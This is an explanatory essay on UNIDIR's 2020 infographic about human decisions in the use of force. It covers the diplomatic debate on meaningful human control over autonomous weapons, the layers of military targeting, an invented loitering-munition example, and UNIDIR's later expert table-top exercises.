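# The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force: UNIDIR's 2020 study

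## What is the study, and what dispute was it written for?

*The human element in decisions about the use of force* is an annotated infographic about how armed forces decide to attack. Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli wrote it for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which lists its publication date as 31 March 2020. It shows the decisions that come before an attack inside a drawing of an iceberg, arranged from the bottom up and beginning with those of political leaders. Notes on the left explain the military significance of each step, and notes on the right give the law that applies to it.

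Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wanted to show that people make critical decisions about force at several levels of command, and that these decisions influence one another. They also wanted to set out the main legal considerations for whoever is deciding at each stage. They wrote for the diplomats and experts debating autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

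UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations. The General Assembly founded it to do independent work on disarmament, and it depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions (United Nations, 2021). It can inform negotiations but has no vote in them. Its researchers had been studying autonomy in weapons since 2013 (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2021).

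The negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and since 2017 they have met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the group is open-ended, so any state party may attend. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text, which helps explain why the agreed language tends to be broad.

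### The rules at stake

All sides in these talks accept that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons. Most of the argument is about three of its rules.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. An air crew may bomb an ammunition depot but not the apartment block next to it. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying one parked army truck would not justify a bomb likely to kill dozens of people in the market around it. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their target and spare civilians. Planners should destroy a bridge at night, when nobody is crossing, if that gains the same advantage as destroying it by day.

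Each rule calls for a judgement about a particular place at a particular time, and autonomy complicates that judgement. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, describes attacks in which the people who plan or order them do not fix when and where force will land. Sensors collect data, and software compares it with stored profiles of targets. A commander who does not know which object the weapon will hit, or when, has less information for weighing the danger to civilians.

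IHL does not directly specify how much a person must know, or at what point, because its treaties do not mention "human control". The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records the view that one can still derive the idea from the duty to comply with the law. One must then infer how much control is needed and at what point.

### Control over what?

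By early 2020, according to UNIDIR's summary of the talks, governments differed on what humans should keep control over. Their proposals included weapons, the critical functions of weapons (selecting and attacking targets), attacks, the targeting process, and the final decision to use force. Most agreed that control had to mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment, but they were struggling to get further than that.

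If people must control the weapon, the focus is on the operator at the console and what that operator can see and stop. If they must control the targeting process, the intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders who examined the target days earlier count as well. A missile strike on coordinates that a headquarters approved a week earlier might meet the second standard even if the person who launched it knew almost nothing about the target.

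Governments also disagreed about what to do. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding instrument to secure human control over critical functions. Others preferred a political declaration or an exchange of good practice, or held that existing law was enough. *Convergence* (2019), a survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, found that European states, at least, appeared to agree that human control was the central element, and that its necessary level and form still had to be specified.

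"Meaningful human control", one of two phrases that dominated the argument, came into the debate through the organisation Article 36, which began publishing on it in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with arguing for such control over individual attacks as a requirement of international law. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, based the idea on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control.

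The American phrase is slightly older. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call it arguably the first official reference to human control, though the directive uses the word "judgment" and the United States has resisted "control". The United States explained why in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. Defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot react to incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement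 may be better. The machine also does not need to make legal assessments itself. A commander could confine an autonomous weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters, much as artillery crews shell an area that is itself a military objective.

Both sides use the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex, and both consider that inadequate. Roff and Moyes argue that this operator lacks meaningful control. The United States argues that the operator may control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise little or no judgement, so it thinks "control" is the wrong thing to measure. The dispute is only partly about words, because a requirement of control over each attack could become a legal limit on weapons, while a requirement of "appropriate" judgement lets each state decide what is appropriate. The United States said openly that it did not want new international standards because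 technology would soon make them obsolete.

Brazil took nearly the opposite position in a working paper of August 2020, a few months after the infographic came out. It called judgement subjective and control objective. It argued that judgement belongs to military doctrine, which lay outside the group's mandate, so the talks should concentrate on how people operate the weapon itself. The paper appears in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation.

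### From a single moment to a chain

Some governments were already looking beyond the operator. In August 2018 the United Kingdom submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a paper on human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". The GGE's chair that year, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, also used the term "touchpoints", and listed them as political direction before development, research, testing, deployment and training, use or abort, and assessment afterwards. Some delegations warned against searching for a "silver bullet" such as the human in the loop, the person who must approve each action. According to the United Nations report, they also maintained that spreading control over many points does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at all of them.

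Australia made a related proposal in March 2019 in a paper on its "System of Control", listed by Reaching Critical Will among that session's documents. An earlier statement by the Australian Mission in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, called a ban premature and asked for the 2019 talks to be closer to military reality, including how modern forces exercise human control. The system includes legal reviews of new weapons, which Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, describe as a means of ensuring that forces operate weapons within acceptable systems of control. This description leaves open what counts as acceptable. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) says such policies usually lack a structure with a legal standard against which performance can be measured.

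The GGE as a whole agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another, on human–machine interaction, in 2019, as Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* reported. Under this principle, (c) in the final list, the interaction may take various forms "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon" and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. States should consider the operational context and the characteristics of the whole weapon system when deciding the quality and extent of the interaction. The principle allows control to happen early or late in the life cycle but sets no minimum at any stage.

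Critics thought the whole list of principles lacked substance. Moyes (2019) reviewed it line by line and wrote that the first principle, that IHL continues to apply, added nothing in itself, as no state had argued otherwise.

In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed the principles and gave the group two more years. The group was to use the principles as a basis for work on a "normative and operational framework", which could mean a treaty or a collection of good practices. It would report to the parties' annual meeting in 2020 and to the treaty's Sixth Review Conference in 2021. The new chair, the Latvian ambassador Janis Karklins, wanted governments to write commentaries on how they applied the principles at home, hoping that common approaches would emerge. He could not make countries change their positions. "I am not a magician," he told a seminar in Rio de Janeiro on 20 February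 2020, according to FUNAG's record.

### Ekelhof's objection

Ekelhof, who then led UNIDIR's work on AI and autonomy, spoke at the same seminar. By then she had been making one argument for about two years. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* describes a side event on targeting practice that she moderated at the GGE's April 2018 session, when she was a doctoral researcher. Later that year she made her case in *Autonomous weapons*, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. She drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and on military exercises she had observed.

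Her first complaint was about labels. She compared the definitions behind "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and similar terms, and found many parallels, with disputes mostly over minor points. Her second, more fundamental complaint was that nearly everyone was examining the relation between one operator and one weapon during use, and assuming that this operator is in control in today's operations.

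She tested the assumption against a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on an overcast night in heavy rain, with bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian damage (low, provided the crew follows the planned precautions), recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted and approved the target.

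In the air, the pilot works through a cycle that military doctrine divides into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The pilot finds the compound by flying to preset coordinates. Fixing would normally mean identifying it, but the pilot cannot see it through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier approval. Tracking a building takes little effort. Legal questions and the risk to civilians usually come up in the target phase, but others have already dealt with them, and because the risk is so low the pilot often needs no further permission. A computer then suggests when to release the weapon, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot's view is so poor that the damage assessment may also need other sources. Ekelhof wrote that the pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

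By Roff and Moyes's second premise, this pilot may not exercise meaningful human control. One could also argue that the pilot does, by knowingly releasing a familiar weapon at a known target on sound information. Ekelhof thought the question of whether the pilot has control was itself mistaken. She proposed asking how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over critical targeting decisions, since many people take those decisions at many points, some of them before anyone has chosen a weapon. She called this "distributed control". She thought meaningful human control could still mark the threshold of acceptable conduct, but only if people applied it to the whole organisation. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof 2019) restated the case for academic readers the following year, and concluded that meaningful human control was neither the only nor the best way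 to describe the human role.

The F-16 case is persuasive as a description of current practice. But it is a favourable example, since the target was a fixed building, there was time to plan, and little harm was expected. Ekelhof granted that the pilot's legal role can be very different when targets appear at short notice. The fact that armed forces divide the work this way also does not show that the division is good enough.

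Heather Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, rejects the narrow reading of meaningful human control. She points out that Moyes's earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon, and that their later work covered the "systems, processes, and doctrines" that uphold control beyond a single engagement. Her correction seems fair as to the theory, but Ekelhof's criticism fits the diplomatic debate better, because the demand Article 36 had made prominent there was for control over individual attacks.

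In Rio she reduced the issue to three questions about human control: what is it for, what does it apply to, and who exercises it? On the first question, she observed that states had not settled whether control should only ensure compliance with existing law or also meet a higher, ethical standard. UNIDIR published the infographic less than six weeks later. It uses existing law as its standard and focuses on the other two questions.

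## Where do people make the decisions that lead to an attack, and can early decisions replace late ones?

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli sort the decisions behind an attack by level of command and draw them as an iceberg, with political leaders at the base. Above them in the drawing, strategic commanders turn the political aim into military objectives, and operational commanders turn those objectives into tasks for particular forces. Tactical commanders direct the units and weapons that meet the enemy. In UNIDIR's Spanish edition, *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the drawing has 24 entries, and 18 of them come before anyone sets out to attack.

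### From the political decision to an approved target

The lowest entry is the decision to use armed force at all. A government, acting alone or in a coalition, may make this decision, as may the UN Security Council, an alliance such as NATO or a regional organisation. The law that applies at this point is the law on resorting to force. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence, and leaders must also take account of any UN mandate. Leaders then set the political aims that guide everyone below them.

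Strategic commanders define the campaign's objectives and the situation that would count as success. They also decide which groups of targets their forces may attack, such as transport or electric power, and which are restricted or forbidden. IHL also applies from the strategic level down.

The strategic level also includes the non-combatant casualty threshold, the number of civilian casualties that political authorities will accept before a commander has to ask a higher level for permission. UNIDIR warns against confusing this threshold with proportionality. If the threshold were five, a commander could order an attack likely to kill three civilians without asking for permission, but the attack would still be illegal if it brought almost no military advantage.

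Rules of engagement state when, where and how forces may use their weapons. They can be stricter than the law but not looser. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) guide for commanders and doctrine writers, *Decision-Making Process in Military Combat Operations* (2013), commanders often negotiate the rules with their superiors and then narrow them for their own subordinates. A superior can also hold back a particular permission, so that a subordinate has to request it whenever it is needed.

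At the operational level, people narrow a category of targets to particular buildings or vehicles. Analysts study how possible targets depend on one another to find those whose loss would matter most. Staff check the intelligence and confirm that each target fits the objectives, the rules of engagement and the law. Air, land, sea and special forces propose targets, and a no-strike list names what they must avoid. Once staff have ranked the targets, specialists work out which weapon to use, and how much of it, to get the desired effect (militaries call this "weaponeering"). They also estimate the harm to civilians. The commander with authority over the strike can then approve it, approve it with limits, suspend it, oppose it or refer it to someone else.

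UNIDIR says in its legal note that the commander must consult legal advisers before approving a target. The treaty rule behind this, Article 82 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, is less strict. It requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level", but not to assign a lawyer to every operator. UNIDIR acknowledges that the role of advisers varies with their training, the type of operation and the culture of the armed forces.

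Tactical planners fill in the details. They consider the size and material of the target, the daily movements of civilians nearby, the best time to attack, how fragments will scatter and the chance of secondary explosions. They also plan for mishaps, including a loss of communications, and may have to modify equipment before the mission. A briefing then gives the crew the main rules of engagement and any special instructions. According to the ICRC, if two plans would work equally well, the commander must choose the one likely to do less harm to civilians and other protected people and places.

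### The visible steps

Execution has the same cycle that Ekelhof's F-16 pilot followed. The definitions below combine UNIDIR's notes with those in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021), which used the iceberg as the basis for exercises with experts.

- Find: forces move through the battlefield and look for the target, using intelligence and live data. They keep assessing the situation on the ground so that they stay within the law.
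- Fix: sensors establish where the target is and how much time is available, and forces confirm that it is the right one. The law and the rules of engagement both require this positive identification.
- Track: forces keep the target identified and watch its surroundings. A change may oblige them to reconsider whether the attack is lawful.
- Target: they make the final checks on the rules of engagement, the law, the danger to civilians and the danger to their own side.
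- Engage: they carry out the attack, usually by releasing a weapon. They can still suspend or cancel it, and the law may require them to.
- Assess: they judge whether the attack worked, whether it complied with the law and whether to strike again.

UNIDIR attaches a legal note to each of these steps, so the study treats legal questions as still open after a commander has approved a target. The ICRC is more explicit that commanders remain legally responsible until the mission ends. It says they should be able to alter, suspend or cancel the mission throughout its execution if the harm to civilians looks excessive.

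### Time pressure, and what the drawing leaves out

The iceberg covers both deliberate and dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to analyse a target rigorously, for example by studying a bridge for a week. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear too late for this, such as a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes. It follows largely the same steps, but much faster, and the crew's briefing may be far less detailed. The general rules of engagement still apply, but staff do less work on the particular target. The argument that people have settled everything in advance is therefore much weaker for dynamic targeting.

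UNIDIR names other conditions that can limit or prevent targeting at any level. They include the type of mission, such as supporting troops in close combat or striking a depot, and the setting, such as a city or the open sea. Bad weather or an enemy who contests the area can also disrupt a careful plan.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call their drawing a simplified overview and say that its vocabulary comes partly from Western military doctrine. They think the underlying ideas apply more widely. The ICRC's guide gives this view some support, since it follows a planning process that, by its account, most armed forces teach, and does not rely on any one country's doctrine.

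A more serious restriction is that the study covers only targeting operations. It leaves out self-defence and combat engagements, in which opposing forces meet directly and targets emerge during the fighting. It therefore excludes much of the existing use of autonomous weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that such weapons were typically defensive and described loitering munitions as the only real offensive type then in use.

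### An invented example: the radar and the bus

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army sends one against an enemy air-defence radar. The munition may strike without anyone approving the final dive, but only once, within 20 minutes, and inside a 2 km by 2 km square.

Many people have made decisions about this strike before the launch. A government chose to fight. Strategic commanders put air-defence radars on the target list and required headquarters to approve any attack likely to kill civilians, under their rules of engagement. Analysts identified this radar, a lawyer reviewed it, and a specialist picked a small warhead. A commander approved the strike and set the limits on area, time and number. Tactical planners noticed a road through the square, found that it was usually empty at night,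 and decided what the munition should do if it lost contact with its crew.

Five minutes after launch, a civilian bus turns onto the road. At 40 km/h, it crosses the square in three minutes. A bus at that speed covers about 13 km in 20 minutes, so someone who checked the square at launch could easily have missed it. The radar is still a lawful target, but the estimate of civilian harm is now wrong.

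| Decision made before launch | Can it still protect the bus? |
|---|---|
| To fight, and to treat air-defence radars as targets | No. |
| To send attacks likely to kill civilians to headquarters | Only if somebody sees the bus and can stop the attack while headquarters decides. |
| To put a nearby clinic on the no-strike list | No. The list covers places known in advance. |
| To attack only objects that emit this radar's signal | Partly. The munition should not mistake the bus for the radar, but the bus may be next to it. |
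| To use a small warhead | Partly. It helps if the bus is far enough away. |
| To allow one strike, in 4 square kilometres and 20 minutes | Partly. The limits reduce the time and area of danger, but the bus is inside both. |
| To close the road | Yes, but soldiers can rarely do this behind enemy lines. |
| To give an operator a video link and the authority to abort | Yes, if the operator notices the bus and the command arrives in time. |
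| To make the munition abandon the attack if it loses contact | Yes, if the link fails before the dive. |

Several early decisions reduce the danger to the bus, even though nobody knows about it when making them. But only a person who can see the bus can weigh the danger to it against the value of destroying the radar. That person may only need to let the munition circle for another three minutes and attack after the bus has gone.

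IHL requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching, nobody will notice the bus. The scope of this duty also depends on when the attack begins, which lawyers dispute. Some think an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger. On their view, the people responsible for the radar strike have to consider what might happen in the square throughout the 20 minutes.

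### Can planning replace control during the attack?

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use that let people judge the specific attack, because its circumstances are still uncertain when someone activates the weapon. They accept that control over an attack may be spread across many people, and cite Ekelhof's earlier work on this. But they also raise an ethical concern that dividing decisions among many people may weaken each person's moral responsibility.

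Amoroso and Tamburrini made a similar objection in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, published in August 2019, some months before the infographic. They criticised the "wider loop", a position they attributed to the Dutch government, in which commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan the attack. They granted that this might have some relevance to deliberate attacks on known objects, but found it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting. They called it deeply problematic when a weapon then operates alone among civilians, because the state has a duty of care towards those civilians but none of its agents can influence what happens to them. They added that loitering weapons make this worse, because the conditions that justified a launch can change while the weapon circles.

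They propose five levels of control, from a human who selects every target to a machine that acts alone after activation. Normally, they think a human should choose the target, though a program may suggest options. For deliberate targeting, they would allow a program to select the target if a human confirms that nothing important has changed and approves the attack. For systems such as Phalanx that defend occupied sites or vehicles, they would accept a human who only supervises and can veto an attack. They reject the lowest level altogether, which would include the radar strike because nobody is involved after launch.

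A defender of the iceberg can reply that the limits on the munition are themselves a form of human control. Boulanin and colleagues agree with much of this. They divide control into three types:

- control over the weapon's parameters of use, including the type of target, the area, the duration, the effects and any fail-safe mechanism;
- control over the environment, for example by keeping civilians out of the area;
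- control through human–machine interaction, which means supervising the weapon and being able to intervene.

Before launch, the army in the radar example would have to choose the warhead, the size of the square and the time limit, and close the road. Only the supervision takes place during the attack, and it requires a munition with a suitable video link, which someone must choose beforehand.

At the workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in Stockholm in June 2019, which Ekelhof attended, experts who disagreed about the future of the technology accepted the three types as a minimum. Some thought that better machines could eventually reduce the need for human control during an attack. A designer might, for instance, program the munition to turn away when it detects a vehicle near the radar. Others thought that IHL requires human judgement however good the machine is.

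A last-second veto can also be a poor safeguard. Boulanin and colleagues review evidence that people supervise automated systems badly. Operators trust a reliable machine too much, let their attention drift, and cannot understand the situation quickly enough in an emergency. The commander in charge of the American Patriot air-defence system asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" after two friendly-fire incidents with the system in Iraq in 2003.

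More supervisors would help, at a price. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee robotic vehicles safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of humans, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. If the warhead counts as one payload, a single munition would need three people and ten would need 21. An army that bought such weapons to save personnel might not accept this requirement.

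The supervisor's video link can also be too slow, or fail completely. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a human decision and the weapon's response at anything from milliseconds to minutes. With a delay of five seconds, the bus would travel about 55 metres before the munition reacted. If an enemy jammed the link completely, only the protections that people had chosen beforehand would remain.

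So the reply is right that early limits matter, but it supports some early decisions much more than others. A commander who sets a 20-minute limit for this radar, knowing about this road, is making a judgement about this attack, unlike officials who wrote the rules of engagement months earlier. Even limits set for one attack may not be enough. Boulanin and colleagues would allow attacks without human supervision only against objects, and only in narrow circumstances where the other controls make it sufficiently certain that no protected people or property are at risk. A radar on an uninhabited island might qualify, but one beside an open road probably would not.

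Article 36 takes a compatible position in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a briefing on draft elements for an international instrument. The briefing supports limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Its main criticism is that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use. A crew that knew the munition well but did not know about the road would not meet that requirement.

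Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call the early decisions critical, but they do not take the position that these critics attack, that early decisions are enough. Their infographic includes the option to cancel an attack at the last step. A government that favours the "wider loop" could use the infographic to show how much control comes before launch, but it would need a separate argument that this control is sufficient.

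Persi Paoli and colleagues later gave a more reassuring description for UNIDIR. They wrote that when forces comply strictly with the relevant laws and rules throughout this process, their use of force is "never random or arbitrary", because decisions at every layer shape and constrain it. The radar strike fits that description up to the launch, since people chose the target, the weapon and the limits with care. Once the bus appears, the strike's compliance with the law depends on whether those people also arranged for someone to notice the bus.

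## What did experts conclude when they applied the framework to autonomous weapons?

Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR used the iceberg framework as the basis for six regional table-top exercises, in which participants talk through invented military situations. The institute wanted to know what autonomy would mean technically, militarily and legally at each step of an attack, and which circumstances make human control more necessary.

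Persi Paoli and colleagues count 198 experts from 75 countries, some nominated by governments and others invited by UNIDIR. The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2022) gives slightly different totals (five exercises, 200 experts, more than 80 countries) and adds that delegations referred to the findings extensively in the GGE. The published list has only 71 countries, so a few may be missing. It includes the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India, but not China, Israel or Turkey.

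### How the exercise worked

All four scenarios took place on land, in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether it was inhabited, whether its location was known, and whether the danger to civilians and civilian infrastructure was low or high. Some of the objects at risk, such as housing, were on a no-strike list.

UNIDIR divided the execution of the attack into five steps, treating fix and track as one. For each step, participants chose one of four kinds of control:

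- Full direct control: the weapon has no autonomy, and an operator controls the whole step.
- Human in the loop: the weapon carries out the step, but a person must validate particular actions.
- Human on the loop: the weapon acts by itself while a person supervises and can correct or stop it.
- Human off the loop: the weapon acts by itself, and nobody supervises or intervenes.

The experts made these choices first in the abstract and then for each scenario. They were to pick the "most suitable" option, but each profession judged suitability by a different standard. Technical experts considered what AI could do at the time or would soon be able to do. Military experts considered whether autonomy would bring an advantage, and legal experts whether it would be lawful. So when the legal experts chose stricter control than the military experts, the two groups did not necessarily disagree, because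 an option can be both advantageous and unlawful.

### The results, step by step

| Step | Overall tendency | Differences between professions |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | The most autonomy | Technical and military experts leaned towards on or off the loop. Legal experts preferred in the loop when the risk to civilians was higher. |
| Target (final checks) | More human involvement when the risk to civilians was higher, and less strict control when it was lower | At higher risk, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while the others also considered in the loop a valid alternative. |
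| Engage | The strictest control in most scenarios. If the location was known and the risk to civilians low or absent, views split almost equally between all four options. | No breakdown published. |
| Assess | The widest spread, across all four options | Technical and legal experts clustered around full direct control and in the loop. Military experts spread across in, on and off the loop. |

The technical experts were about as relaxed as the officers about letting a machine search for a target (the first row), but nearly as cautious as the lawyers about letting it assess the result (the last row). Persi Paoli and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that the assess step includes deciding whether to attack again, so a machine that handled it alone could start a second attack.

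The experts also found that the autonomy they could accept at one step depended on the steps before and after it. In the earlier example of a munition sent against a radar, little can go wrong if the munition times its own dive just after an officer has confirmed on live video that the object is the radar and that the road beside it is empty. But if the munition has found and identified the object on its own, the officer who approves the dive is the first person to look at it, and needs more time and better pictures. With four options at each of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to arrange control over a single attack. Averages for each step cannot show which arrangements the experts would have accepted as a whole.

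Legal experts thought that full direct control was not always necessary. Depending on the circumstances, a person who validates the weapon's actions or can veto them might be enough for humans to keep "legal ownership" of the attack. But this assumed that the operator could always communicate with the weapon. Some military experts considered the ability to work without communications a main attraction of autonomy, while others objected that a commander who lost contact could no longer follow what the weapon was doing or intervene. The legal experts' more permissive answers therefore do not cover one of the situations in which armed forces might want autonomy most. For that situation, the legal experts asked for technical and military safeguards against unlawful action but did not settle what these should be.

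### Did the experts reject full autonomy?

Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that a weapon is "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible" if it carries out the whole targeting cycle without "any form of human control or supervision". They introduce this with "we might conclude" but don't otherwise qualify it.

Most experts chose options that kept a person involved, but few chose full direct control throughout, and few chose "off the loop" throughout. Military experts said that armed forces have no incentive to deploy a weapon they do not understand or cannot constrain.

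But some participants chose off the loop, and the group reached no consensus. In the easiest case for the engage step, where the location was known and civilians faced little or no risk, participants split almost equally between four options, so about a quarter would have let the weapon fire unsupervised. This is a rough inference because UNIDIR published no vote counts. It used the scores to start discussions and did not intend them for statistical analysis.

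The experts' conclusions about feasibility are the most dated. In 2021 a common view among the technical experts was that the best AI was "highly brittle", coped badly with slightly unexpected inputs, and would stay that way for the foreseeable future. UNIDIR asked participants to assume that progress over the next five to ten years would be incremental. AI has advanced much faster than that, so their verdict can only be read as a judgement about the technology of 2021. Their comparison with self-driving cars is still useful. People adapt roads to help those cars, with signs and sensors, whereas an enemy will try to jam, deceive and hide from an autonomous weapon. Good results elsewhere do not show that a weapon will recognise a camouflaged vehicle under those conditions.

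The same report lists as an open legal question whether artificial agents, as well as natural persons, may make the value judgements that IHL requires. If that question is open, the experts had not established that full autonomy is always illegal. UNIDIR (2026) also records an argument that current IHL does not specifically and precisely require a human element. On that view, an attack without human supervision would be unlawful if it broke a rule such as distinction or proportionality, but not simply because no human took part.

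The conclusion is also broader than the scenarios, which covered land warfare between states. They did not include, for example, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea. UNIDIR stressed that observations from one context do not transfer to others.

The phrase "any form of human control" is ambiguous. Nobody supervises the radar munition after launch, but a commander has limited where and for how long it may search for targets. If such limits count as human control, the conclusion rules out only weapons that nobody has constrained at all, which hardly anyone defends. If they do not count, the conclusion rules out the munition too, but it is then hard to reconcile with the iceberg, which includes early decisions in the human element. The safest reading is that most experts, faced with four land scenarios, wanted a person involved somewhere in the execution of the attack and disagreed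 about where.

### The layers the exercise left out

UNIDIR had planned to cover more than the execution of the attack, but after a pilot session it limited the exercise to that stage to leave more time for detailed discussion. Participants therefore did not test how much control earlier decisions provide, though UNIDIR still called those decisions critically important.

The legal findings repeat UNIDIR's view that lawful force is never random or arbitrary, but they add little independent support for it because UNIDIR built the exercise on that view. A complaint from some participants is better evidence. They said the scenarios gave no information about their own forces' organisation, the enemy's capabilities or the wider situation, which they considered key to judging how much autonomy to allow. In a real operation, people would have dealt with much of this in the earlier layers. The complaint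 suggests that experts struggle to judge the last steps of an attack in isolation, as Ekelhof had argued.

In 2021 UNIDIR wrote that a second series, on the invisible part of the iceberg, was under development. The institute's public record for the next two years does not mention it. The only exercise report listed in UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which runs to December 2023, is the one from 2021. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2023) describes other work on autonomous weapons during 2022, including a comparison of governments' proposals, a round table with more than 30 delegations and research on human–machine interfaces. UNIDIR says it widened its research in 2023 to military AI beyond weapons.

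### Software that proposes the targets

The exercise also excluded AI decision-support systems, which help people analyse information, propose targets or plan attacks but do not release weapons. Excluding them made the discussion manageable, but it leaves a larger gap now because armed forces use such software in the layers the exercise skipped.

US forces used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Ukraine is training targeting models on real battlefield data inside Delta, its command system for identifying and engaging targets, as cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports. Israel reportedly used the Lavender and Gospel tools in Gaza. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence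 in the military domain* explains that these count as "decision support" because a human technically has to approve the targets they select.

If software prepares some of the target analysis or the estimates of civilian harm and people approve the results, the arrangement still counts as "human in the loop", the second strictest of UNIDIR's four options. But this category only means that someone has to approve. An officer who receives 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, yet is as much "in the loop" as one who spends a week on a single bridge. The person in Roff and Moyes's example who just presses a button may now be doing so at a headquarters, days before the attack.

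People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which researchers call automation bias. Project Ploughshares warns that approval can become "rubber-stamping", and time pressure makes this more likely. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes a race in which armed forces speed up their decisions to keep pace with rivals, leaving less time for human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks governments to keep the speed and scale of these systems within their users' cognitive capacities and to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice.

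All this makes Ekelhof's F-16 example less reassuring, because control spread over many people is worth much less if they all depend on the same unverified information. The pilot relied on the people who had vetted the target. If they had mostly trusted a program's recommendation, possibly nobody would have looked closely at the compound. One wrong entry in a database could pass into the target file, the estimate of civilian harm and the crew's briefing, and each person who approved the attack would be repeating the same mistake.

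Decision-support software can also improve human decisions. UNIDIR notes the argument that humans are sometimes more of a liability than an asset, since many violations of IHL result from human acts and decisions. A program that pointed out a clinic beside the target could keep a tired officer from overlooking it. Whether such software helps depends on what it shows, how much time people have and whether they feel able to reject its advice.

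*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes a different UNIDIR exercise, held at five regional consultations in 2025, that came closer to addressing these questions. It was not presented as the missing second series, and it dealt with buying and using military AI rather than with the layers of the iceberg. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems as a conflict escalated. One of the systems was software to help commanders make decisions, including decisions to use force.

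Each participant voted for three of ten safeguards per system. For the decision-support software, high shares of the vote went to repeated legal reviews, the supplier's responsibility for keeping the system reliable, and access to pre-deployment information such as training data and test methods. Independent outside audits received few votes for any of the three systems, and some participants worried about confidentiality. As in 2021, the votes showed the participants' priorities, not the positions of whole regions.

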